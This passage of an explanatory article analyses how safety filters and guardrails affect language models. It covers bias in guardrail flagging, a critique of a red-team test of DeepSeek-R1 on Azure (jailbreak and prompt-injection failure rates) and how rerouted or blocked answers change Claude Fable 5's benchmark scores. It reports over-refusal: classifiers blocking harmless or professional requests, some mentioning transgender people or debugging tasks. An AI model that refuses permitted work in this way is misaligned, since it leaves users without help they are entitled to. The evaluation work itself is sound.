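| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 47.3% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 61.4% |
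| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% | 46.4% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

All three models flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. They also flagged sentences about women much more often than sentences about men.

These differences aren't necessarily differences in false-positive rates, because the sentences about each group were different. Nearly all the Central American sentences contained a listed sexual term, compared with fewer than half of the Western European ones. If many of the Central American sentences came from sexual advertisements, the guardrails may have reacted more to the advertising than to the region.

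The same problem affects the comparison between transgender and cisgender people. The list flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.6 times as often, close to the gap in the guardrails' results, so sexual wording could explain much of that gap. Even then, the flags could be wrong, because such lists also catch sex education and ordinary writing by queer people. For women, the gap in the guardrails' results is a little larger than on the list, so sexual wording probably explains less of it.

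The results for non-binary people are less consistent than the paper's text suggests. The text describes the guardrails as more sensitive to mentions of non-binary people than to mentions of men, but the paper's table shows that Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often, while Qwen3Guard flagged them more often. Qwen3Guard's rates for every group also include a middle label, "controversial", which a company might choose to let through.

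Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged, which supports the view that the guardrails flagged too much. For example, Qwen3Guard labelled a sentence about how a doctor examines a wart as controversial, but an annotator wanted to keep it because removing it would lose health information.

The 91.3% isn't a general false-positive rate either. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss it. The two students gave the same answer in 85% of cases, but their agreement beyond chance was moderate.

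None of this measures a vendor's own service, so the rates don't carry over to Azure or to Anthropic's classifiers. A tester could check one of those by writing pairs of harmless requests that differ only in the group they mention. If "I'm a trans woman and my partner hits me" is blocked more often than "I'm a woman and my partner hits me", the difference must come from the word "trans". The tester would need many such pairs, covering the situations where a block could do the most harm.

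Testers should also run the same pairs on the model without the filter, because training can cause unequal refusals too. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer 3 of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the 17 that didn't. If the three refusals had fallen on prompts at random, all three would have been on prompts that mentioned an identity about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. Most of the refusals in the study were statements that the model couldn't give medical advice, which looks like trained behaviour.

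## Whether a measured rise in failures is real, tested on DeepSeek-R1 on Azure

In March 2025, the security company AppSOC (now PointGuard AI) tested DeepSeek-R1 on Azure with Microsoft's content filters on and off. In most categories the model failed less often with the filters on. But failures in supply-chain advice, which covers the software packages a model recommends, rose from 5.8% to 6.9%. AppSOC suggested that the filters might be interfering with useful behaviour.

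The published figures aren't detailed enough to show that the measured rise in failures is real. Chance could easily produce such a small rise unless the company ran thousands of prompts, and its public pages don't say how many it ran. The way it counted blocked requests could also have produced the rise. For prompt injection, another category, the company has published contradictory accounts of whether the filters helped.

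### Results in eight categories

| Category | Failure rate without filters | Failure rate with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxicity | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Training data leakage | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| Hallucinations (false or made-up answers) | 50.4% | 0% |
| Supply-chain advice | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Prompt injection, according to the blog | 57.1% | 40% |
| Malware generation | 96.7% | 93.8% |
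| Virus creation | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Overall risk score, out of 10 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker's text overrides the instructions the model is supposed to follow. In the supply-chain failures, according to Information Security Buzz, the model made up software packages or recommended unsafe ones. A made-up name is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under it and wait for programmers to install it.

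Most of these results fit what Azure's default classifiers are built to detect. Toxicity and jailbreaking, which the classifiers cover, both fell sharply. The classifiers don't detect malware, and the malware and virus results barely changed. They also don't test whether a software package exists, and supply-chain failures changed only slightly. The disappearance of hallucinations doesn't fit this pattern.

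The overall risk score is a poor measure of the filters' effect. AppSOC calculated it from test results together with the publisher's location, licences, network exposure, downloads and user-reported problems, and a filter doesn't change factors such as location or downloads. PointGuard AI's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* describes an earlier test in which a model that failed 91% of jailbreak tests scored 8.3, the same as the filtered model that failed 5%.

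PointGuard AI sells security products for AI systems and recommends them in the same blog post, so it benefits if customers think Microsoft's filters are inadequate. Its figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to want to see the data behind them.

### Opposite accounts of prompt injection

PointGuard AI wrote on its blog that the prompt injection failure rate was 57.1% without filters and that "filters reduced that to 40%". But in the edition of its *PointGuard Labs Report* that compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen-2.5, the company wrote that the filters "produced worse results for Prompt Injection (57.1% vs. 40%)".

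A third page, the edition of PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* about Azure's guardrails, is ambiguous. The company wrote that the filters reduced these failures but gave the figures as "57.1% vs. 40%". Every other pair on that page lists the rate with filters first, which would make 57.1% the filtered rate. The company published the same wording and figures under its old name, AppSOC.

There is some evidence for each direction:

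- **For a fall:** the blog states which figure belongs to which condition. It also describes supply-chain advice as the only category in which the filters seemed to make things worse. Information Security Buzz reported a fall too, though it was summarising the company's findings and didn't run its own test.
- **For a rise:** one page says outright that the results got worse, and the order of the figures on two pages agrees with it.

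It is still unclear whether failures rose or fell with filtering. If the filtered rate was 57.1%, prompt injection failures rose by 17 percentage points, about fifteen times the rise in supply-chain failures.

### Could the supply-chain rise be chance?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so two tests of the same system often give slightly different failure rates. A tester needs enough prompts to tell a real change from this variation.

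A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the two sets of results are independent, the number of prompts needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 is the standard value for a 5% false-alarm risk, and 0.84 is the standard value for 80% power. With rates of 5.8% and 6.9%, n is about 7,700, so the company would have needed about 15,400 supply-chain results in total.

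The same formula gives very different answers for the other categories. It is only a rough guide when the samples are small.

| Category | Gap in percentage points | Prompts needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 50.4 | Under 20 |
| Jailbreaking | 32.6 | About 20 |
| Training data leakage | 22.7 | About 50 |
| Prompt injection | 17.1, direction unclear | About 130 |
| Toxicity | 10.8 | About 110 |
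| Malware generation | 2.9 | About 840 |
| Supply-chain advice | 1.1 | About 7,700 |

A small test could therefore have shown the fall in jailbreaking, but confirming the rise in supply-chain failures would take a much larger one. The slight improvement on malware is also doubtful.

The Azure test's sample size is not public. ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025) reported 6,400 tests in AppSOC's earlier testing of DeepSeek-R1. If the Azure test used 6,400 prompts in each condition, divided equally among the eight categories, each category would have 800 prompts per condition. The 95% confidence interval for the supply-chain change would then run from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 3.5. A test that size would detect a real rise of 1.1 points only about 15% of the time.

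If the company scored the same number of prompts in both conditions, the smallest number that could give rounded failure rates of 5.8% and 6.9% is 173, with 10 failures without filters and 12 with them. The reported rise could therefore be just two extra failures.

These calculations all treat the results as independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to fail together, as do repeated attempts at one prompt, so a test that relied on them would need more results than calculated. Running the same prompts with and without the filter and comparing each pair of results usually reduces the number needed.

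### Eight chances of a false alarm

The company also tested many categories at once, and each one was another chance for a misleading result. If the filters had no real effect in any of the eight categories, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

$$1-0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

This again assumes independence. It includes false improvements as well as false rises. The chance of at least one false rise is about 18%.

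But the company's public pages include no significance tests, so even a tiny rise can look like a finding. If the filters have no effect on supply-chain advice, malware or viruses, and each result is equally likely to move up or down by chance, at least one of the three will still rise 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

Supply-chain results have also varied far more for other reasons. The company said DeepSeek-R1 on Azure gave similar results to the versions it had tested before, but its published figures mostly disagree:

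| Category | Earlier test | Azure test, without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 91% | 37.6% |
| Supply-chain advice | 72% | 5.8% |
| Toxicity | 68% | 14.8% |
| Hallucinations | 81% | 50.4% |
| Malware generation | 93% | 96.7% |

The results may differ because the company tested a different model. A caption in its account of the earlier test names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is far smaller than the full DeepSeek-R1. The prompts or the scoring may also have changed. Something other than a filter changed the supply-chain rate by 66 points, so a change of 1.1 points is weak evidence of a filter's effect unless everything else stayed the same.

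### Dropping blocked prompts can raise the failure rate

Chance isn't the only explanation. Leaving blocked prompts out of the total can also raise a failure rate, which is the *denominator effect*. In this hypothetical example, the model makes the same four bad recommendations in every row:

| Hypothetical run | Failures | Prompts counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filters | 4 | 69 | 5.8% |
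| With filters, keeping 11 blocked prompts | 4 | 69 | 5.8% |
| With filters, dropping 11 blocked prompts | 4 | 58 | 6.9% |

The last row reproduces the published rise exactly, even though the number of bad recommendations did not increase. Users only lost 11 harmless answers.

Some testing tools leave out results they can't score. According to garak's *Reporting*, the language-model vulnerability scanner excludes unscoreable outputs from the denominator. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes a similar rule for attacks that end in an error, but that tool prints the number excluded beside the rate. Both rules are reasonable as long as readers can see how many results were excluded. There is no public evidence that AppSOC used either rule.

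The denominator effect is possible here but not especially likely. To produce the measured rise, about 16% of the supply-chain prompts would have had to drop out, whatever the sample size, and the model would have had to pass all of them otherwise. A harm filter is unlikely to block one in six questions about software packages, although failed connections could account for some of the missing results.

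The effect is easier to believe for prompt injection, if those failures really rose. In another hypothetical, the model fails 40 of 100 injection tests without filters. The filter then blocks 30 attacks that the model would have resisted, and the tester drops them from the total. The failure rate rises from 40% to 57.1%, because the same 40 failures are now out of 70 tests. A filter could plausibly block 30% of injection attacks, but it would probably also block some that would have succeeded, which would bring the rate back down.

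Counting blocks as failures could also explain the supply-chain result. If the model gave bad advice on 58 of 1,000 prompts and the filter wrongly blocked another 11, only about 1% of the total, the failure rate would rise from 5.8% to 6.9%. The number of dangerous answers users see would not change.

The hardest explanation to support is the company's suggestion that Azure's filter interfered with the model's behaviour, because the filter blocks text and can't generate a package name. Chance is the simplest explanation, and the scoring rules could have contributed.

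### Why did hallucinations disappear?

The company called the drop in hallucination failures from 50.4% to 0% one of the most positive results of the filters. The drop is far too large to be chance. If the true failure rate had stayed at 50.4%, even ten passes in a row would happen only about once in 1,100 tries. A rate of 50.4% requires at least 113 scored results, so the unfiltered model must have failed at least 57 times.

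But Microsoft's default filter screens for four categories of harm, and a false date or an invented book fits none of them. The closest feature is Azure's optional check for claims that the supplied sources don't support, which Microsoft lists as available only for streamed answers and in four regions. Even if AppSOC had switched it on, the check would have had to catch every hallucination.

More likely, the scoring software recorded blocked or failed calls as passes, though this is an inference because the company hasn't published how it scored them. An error message or a blank response contains no false claims, so a grader that checks for them could easily pass it. Failed calls are more plausible than blocks, because a harm filter would be unlikely to flag so many factual questions.

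Other tools have made this mistake or warn users about it:

- Karuppiah (2025), in *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, asked whether to trust a report from Microsoft's own software for simulated attacks. The calls had failed with 404 errors, which mean that the server couldn't find what the program asked for, yet the report gave an attack success rate of zero. A Microsoft moderator recommended treating the report as invalid.
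- Promptfoo's *Guardrails* describes an optional setting that passes the whole test whenever a filter flags it, even if another grader found the answer unsafe. Promptfoo warns against using it with filters that only label answers, because users would still see the unsafe text.
- In Strands Agents, the data field that records whether the system passed is always true for an attack that ended in an error. The documentation tells users to read a different field, but a program that reads the wrong one will count errors as passes.

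Such a fault would have to be confined to certain categories, because the filtered model still failed more than 93% of the malware and virus tests, so most of those calls must have worked. The company also reported that the filters eliminated failures in a category called "Glitch", which its blog leaves out. The name usually refers to odd strings of text that make models behave erratically, and it isn't obvious why a harm filter would stop those either. Two unexplained failure rates of zero make a problem with the run or the scoring more likely.

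If the software did count failed calls as passes, the measured falls in jailbreaking, toxicity and data leakage could also be too large. Counting a blocked jailbreak as a pass is fair, because the attack failed. But a call that never reached Azure gives no evidence about the filter, so a tester should run it again.

### What the company would have to publish

The company offers fuller reports to people who fill in a form, and those may include some of the missing details. To settle the questions its public pages raise, it would have to publish:

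- **Counts for each category, with and without filters.** Labelled counts for prompt injection would show which page is right. garak's *Reading the results* gives a simple model to follow, printing "17/ 20" next to a failure rate of 15%. By default garak also adds a confidence interval when there are at least 30 results.
- **The number of attempts at each prompt.** A hundred attempts at one prompt are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of a hundred prompts. The company should also explain how it scored a prompt that failed only some of the time.
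- **Separate totals for answers, trained refusals, filter blocks and failed calls, and the score each received.** These would show whether the supply-chain denominator changed and whether errors became passes in the hallucination test.
- **The filter settings in both conditions.** Microsoft's approval rule for switching the filter off may not have applied to DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, so the company should say exactly what it turned off.
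- **The model version, sampling settings and dates of both runs.** Without these, a change in the model or in Azure's service could look like an effect of the filter.
- **The prompts and answers, matched across the two conditions.** Dangerous prompts could go to trusted reviewers only. The supply-chain and hallucination tests should be safer to release, and if the supply-chain rise really came from 10 failures against 12, a reviewer could read all 22 answers in an afternoon.

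## How to count blocked and rerouted answers, with Claude Fable 5 as the case

When a filter sends a flagged question to another model, a tester has to decide which model's answer to score. On one set of science questions, that decision moved Claude Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted, and reported several results for both. These results compare one model under two known sets of safeguards, which the DeepSeek-R1 test did not do.

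### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to a natural experiment, a useful comparison that nobody set up as an experiment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without these safeguards, so a gap between the two on the same test should come from the filter or from chance.

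The card's summary of capability tests gives a score for both on only four.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Fable 5 lost almost nothing on three of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench it lost 3.7 points, and in 20.9% of trials a safety refusal switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If the filter didn't affect the other trials, the average loss in the rerouted trials was nearly 18 points (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

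This loss is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the full test. The flagged tasks may be ones where the two models differ most, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over half-finished work. Chance could also explain much of the loss. If Anthropic ran 445 trials of each system, as it did for Mythos 5, and the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since both systems attempted the same 89 tasks.

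Anthropic also ran both through its safety tests. These are the results on the API, the interface that customers' programs use, without a system prompt.

| Safety test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all subjects: safe answers | 97.09% | 96.94% |
| Harmless requests, all subjects: refusals | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Child safety: safe answers | 100% | 100% |
| Child safety, long conversations: appropriate conduct | 89% | 88% |
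| Self-harm: safe answers | 99.67% | 99.34% |
| Self-harm, long conversations: appropriate conduct | 54% | 58% |
| Disordered eating: safe answers | 97.88% | 97.88% |
| Elections: safe answers | 100% | 99.33% |

Neither system refused any harmless request about child safety, self-harm, disordered eating or elections. The differences in the table are all small given the size of the tests. The margin of error on long conversations about self-harm is ±14 points, and the gap on elections is two prompts out of 300. These results are expected because Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover those subjects.

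The tiny refusal rates don't show that Fable 5's filter makes few mistakes. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5 with model switching active, so a wrongly flagged request could get an answer from Opus 4.8 and never count as a refusal.

Anyone comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 also has to use the same system prompt for both. Fable 5's score for long conversations about self-harm rose from 58% to 96% with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its chat service. Mythos 5 isn't on that service, so anyone who compared it with Fable 5 there would wrongly credit the filter with the improvement that came from the prompt.

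### The missing scores in cybersecurity and biology

The comparison is weakest in the fields where the filter fires most often. Anthropic gave no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because, it said, the classifiers fired consistently on these tests and left the model performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The card's summary also has no Fable 5 score on BioMysteryBench, a biology test. If Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8, its fallback, in both fields, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is a rough estimate of how much performance the filter removes.

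| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a working exploit, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a serious memory flaw exploited | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| BioMysteryBench, human set | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | 46.1% | 40% |

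By this estimate, the filter removes about 6 points on CyberGym and about 80 on the Firefox test. Anthropic wanted to keep exploit-writing away from the public, so most of the Firefox drop is intended. The biology gaps are fairly small.

Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 but didn't publish a measurement. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5 had therefore often done a good deal of work before the flag, and Opus 4.8 might do better continuing that work than starting from scratch.

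Anthropic's launch announcement included a chart of cyber tests on which Fable 5 made no progress. For that chart, Anthropic used a mode that blocks flagged answers instead of rerouting them. The company's documents therefore give two accounts of Fable 5's cybersecurity ability. One puts it roughly level with Opus 4.8 and the other at zero, and both can be right because they count flagged tasks differently.

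### Three ways to score a flagged task

Let f be the share of tasks the filter reroutes, K Fable 5's score on the remaining tasks, and R the fallback model's score on the rerouted tasks. Evaluators have used three rules.

| Rule | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the fallback | (1 − f)K + fR | How well does a customer do with fallback switched on? |
| Score flagged tasks zero | (1 − f)K | How well does a customer do without fallback? |
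| Count kept tasks only | K | How well does Fable 5 do on tasks its filter lets it finish? |

The result of crediting the fallback is a *blended score*:

$$B = (1-f)K + fR$$

Suppose the filter reroutes 20% of tasks to Opus 4.8, which scores 60% on them, and Fable 5 scores 90% on the rest. The overall score is 84% if Opus 4.8's answers count, 72% if rerouted tasks count as zero, and 90% if they are excluded.

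Scoring a flagged task zero reflects what API customers get if they haven't set up fallback, which is no answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every call must request fallback, and that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave it out. The same product may therefore return a fallback answer in one feature and no answer in another.

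A tester can also apply the zero rule by accident. *Fallbacks*, part of UK AISI's documentation for its testing software Inspect, notes that a refusal typically scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect can instead retry on a fallback model and record which model answered, or stop with an error.

Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. The blended score minus the zero-rule score equals fR, and the zero-rule score divided by (1 − f) equals K. If an evaluator publishes both scores and the share rerouted, readers can calculate K and R.

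### From second place to 94th

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, found that Fable 5 refused many API requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity, so it ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the scores under both rules. Fable 5 got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second when the fallback was credited, but got 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures.

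Those two scores show roughly how many questions the filter rerouted. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference between the scores, 37.6% of all questions, so the filter rerouted at least that many. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all questions correctly by itself, so the filter rerouted at most 44.4%. Fable 5 therefore scored between 89% and 100% on the questions that weren't rerouted. Neither 55.56% nor 94th place measures how well it understands science.

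Yet the blended score has the opposite fault. Opus 4.8 answered about four in ten of the questions behind Fable 5's second place.

On the Vals Index, a broader composite, the same rule change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A chemist who relied on that small average loss would badly underestimate the effect on their own work.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail for the September model. Vals ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, published scores under both rules, and for some tests gave the number of tasks that involved a fallback. The kept-only scores below are calculated from Vals's figures.

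| Test, Fable 5.1 | Tasks with fallback | Fallback credited | Scored zero | Kept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

The same SRE Bench run can give Fable 5.1 a score of about 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on how blocked and rerouted answers are counted. The effect on other benchmarks was small. The Vals Index score fell from 67.87% to 66.85%, and scores on two legal benchmarks each fell by less than a point.

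Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, counted all fallback answers toward Fable 5's score. The Batch reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and came first with 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8. That puts Opus 4.8 at about 62.7. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the rerouted tasks as on the rest, scoring those tasks zero would have lowered Fable 5's score by about five points, to below Opus 4.8's.

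Even a small share of refusals can reverse a close result. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 scenarios that both had completed, and Fable 5 led 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded another 26 scenarios, which Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Scoring those as zero would lower Fable 5's average to about 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on them as on the others, its average would stay near 92.0, and it would lead by about 1.7 points.

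### What share of the work did the fallback do?

All of these calculations need f, and evaluators don't count it in the same way. It also depends heavily on the tasks:

- Under 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data from users.
- Roughly 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index.
- 20.9% of trials in Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench.
- Between 38% and 44% of questions in GPQA Diamond.
- More than 99% of episodes in ExploitBench.

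Hard public tests contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does, so a company that wants to predict its own results should use its own value of f in the formula.

In long tasks, the fallback rate also depends on whether the tester counts individual steps or sessions with at least one fallback. Kilo, a coding-tool company, counted steps and found that Opus had handled 861 of 5,408, or 16%. These were very unevenly spread, and in 53 sessions Opus handled every step, including one session of 31 steps. Kilo also warned that its tasks lean towards debugging and code review, so its rate is higher than the one Anthropic reports for all users.

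Testers can easily undercount rerouted answers. The API places a marker in the answer when it switches models, but once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to the fallback model without a marker. Bricken and colleagues recommend reading the usage record instead, which lists every model that worked on the turn. A tester who searched only for markers could credit Fable 5 with most of a conversation that Opus 4.8 had written.

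### Agents' Last Exam and its missing refusals

The Batch gives separate scores for kept and rerouted tasks on only one evaluation, Agents' Last Exam. This test of long professional tasks is co-led by a research centre at UC Berkeley. The middle column below covers only the tasks that Fable 5 finished without help.

| Model | Tasks Fable 5 kept | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with fallback | 22.8% | 22.0% |
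| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | not reported |

On the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Rearranging the formula gives the share that the filter must have rerouted:

$$f = \frac{K-B}{K-R} = \frac{22.8-22.0}{22.8-17.6} \approx 15\%$$

The published scores are rounded, so the true value could be from about 13% to 18%. But the same article says Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. At that rate, the overall score should have been 21.0%.

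The article doesn't reconcile these figures. The 35% may include tasks where the model refused one step and then carried on, or the evaluators may have left some refused tasks out of the rerouted group. The overall score could also weight tasks unequally. The evaluators' counts would show how the figures fit together. Until those are available, the 17.6% is hard to interpret because it isn't clear which tasks it covers. The number of tasks involved could also be small. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, says that version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks, so 15% would be about 19 tasks.

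### Why kept and rerouted tasks aren't alike

The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% does not necessarily measure the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The same caution applies to the larger gap on SRE Bench, where Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled without a fallback (42%), and the runs that needed a fallback solved 32 of 195 (16%).

These comparisons don't measure the difference between the models, because the filter determined which tasks went into each group. It selects tasks by subject, and those subjects may be harder or easier for every model. A fallback model that takes over partway also continues from the first model's work, good or bad, and some tasks in the fallback group may have been done mostly by Fable 5.

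A tester can separate these effects in two ways. One is to run the fallback model alone, from the start, on the same flagged tasks and compare that with the rerouted result, which shows the effect of switching partway. The other is to check how a third model did on each group of tasks, which shows whether the flagged tasks were harder in general.

The Agents' Last Exam figures allow a rough version of the second check. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks Fable 5 kept and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done slightly better on the rerouted tasks, which means they were no harder for it than the rest. Fable 5's lower score on them therefore probably came from the weaker model or the switch. This is only a hint, since the groups are small and a task that is easy for one model can be hard for another.

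What a customer most wants to know is how much the filter costs, which is

$$\text{loss} = f\,(M-R)$$

where M is the score the unfiltered model would have got on the same rerouted tasks. For Fable 5, that means running Mythos 5 on the flagged tasks. Anthropic can do this, but it didn't release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers can measure f and R and have to guess at M.

### BridgeBench's fall from 86.2 to 25.9

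After Fable 5 returned in July with an extra cybersecurity classifier, BridgeMind, which runs a set of coding tests called BridgeBench, tested it again. The model's reported debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The filter had rerouted nine of the twelve tasks in TypeScript, a programming language, and BridgeMind had scored all nine as zero, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model had become worse at programming.

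Suppose Fable 5 was exactly as good as before and averaged 86.2 on the three tasks that were not scored as zero. With zeros on the other nine, its average over all twelve would be 21.6 (3 × 86.2 ÷ 12). The zeros are therefore enough to explain a drop of this size, so the headline score is not evidence that the model itself got worse.

BridgeMind reported a score of 25.9, but even perfect marks on the three remaining tasks would bring the average to only 25.0. Something else must affect the score, such as tasks in other languages, partial credit, or unequal weights. If the model did as well as before on the tasks that weren't scored zero, the zeroed tasks made up about 70% of the score's weight.

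BridgeMind could settle whether the model changed if it published before-and-after results for the kept tasks alone. Critics asked for something similar when BridgeBench reported an earlier decline in Claude Opus 4.6. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the set of tasks had changed between the two tests, and nobody had repeated the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

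Another company's test suggests the new classifier did hurt debugging, though much less. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the June and July versions on two sets of tasks.

| Mercor's test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: observability (diagnosing faults from system data) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

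Almost the entire loss came from diagnosing faults. Mercor attributes it to the new classifier, which sends blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. That fits Anthropic's warning that the classifier would flag more routine debugging. The professional services result barely changed, from 246 tasks solved out of 480 to 243, so a general decline in the model is unlikely to explain the loss.

Mercor doesn't report what share of tasks was rerouted, and the share needed to explain the drop in the observability score depends on how Mercor scored those tasks. If it counted them as zero, rerouting about 28% of observability tasks would produce the drop. If it scored the answers Opus 4.8 gave instead, the share would have to be nearly 80%, assuming Opus 4.8 did as well on observability tasks as on the whole software test, where it scored 45.3%. Both estimates assume that the flagged tasks were no harder than the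 others.

### Should a leaderboard rank the model or the product?

The Batch argues for ranking the product with its classifiers on, because the public can't use the model without them. Only a small group of partners can. It says evaluators should report what developers can count on in practice. Anthropic takes the same approach in its capability table, where Fable 5's scores include the effects of the production safeguards and Opus 4.8's answers to rerouted requests.

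On the other hand, a blended score credits one model with another model's answers. It can also hide a very strict filter. If the fallback is nearly as good as the main model, a vendor can reroute almost every request and barely drop in the rankings, even though customers are paying for a model that seldom answers. Fable 5's list price was twice that of Opus 4.8.

Some purposes also require testing the model without its classifiers. Anthropic tested cyber abilities on Mythos 5 because it wanted to know how dangerous the underlying model was. It also used Mythos 5 for its agent safety tests, explaining that with Fable 5 it couldn't have told the classifiers' interventions from the model's own behaviour. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is getting better at biology also needs results from the underlying model, and a score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond would mislead them badly.

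Product scores also go out of date. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, as it did in July, and a better fallback model would raise Fable 5's blended score without any change to Fable 5 itself. A product ranking therefore needs a date and the name of the fallback model.

The product score is the right one for a customer choosing what to buy, as long as it is reported with the share of answers rerouted in the subjects that customer works in. Judging risk or scientific progress calls for the bare model's score, which only the vendor can currently provide.

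Vals partly did this in September, when it reported how many tasks used a fallback in some of its Fable 5.1 tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 at launch because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

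## How to compare a model with and without its filter

A tester can learn whether a filter makes a model worse by sending the model the same prompts with the filter on and off, then studying the prompts whose results change. Keeping everything else the same is hard because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, vendors update their models and filters, and some calls fail.

### Fixing everything except the filter

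Before the first run, the tester should write down and freeze:

- the model's exact version, host and system prompt
- the sampling settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how much the model's answers vary
- the filter's threshold in each category, for prompts and for answers, and which yes-or-no checks are on
- the prompts themselves
- the scoring rules, including how to count blocked, rerouted and failed requests.

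A general model name isn't enough to identify the version tested, because a vendor can point the name at a newer version. Hu and colleagues recorded several of their models only by such names, and warn that regenerating the answers may give different results.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) give a good example of freezing a test in *RefusalBench*. They locked their prompts in a public code repository before running any model, then compared how often 19 models refused requests about protein design, using the same system prompt throughout. Their definition of a refusal was less consistent. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. The overall rate hardly changes (30.4% or 30.2%), but a difference of two prompts in 1,000 could matter when a filter's effect is about ten in 1,000.

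The tester should run both conditions over the same hours, in random order, so that any update the vendor makes partway through affects both about equally.

It is also wise to tell the vendor about the test. Microsoft monitors Azure for misuse separately from the filter, and hundreds of harmful prompts from one account could look like an attack.

### Three kinds of prompt in every category

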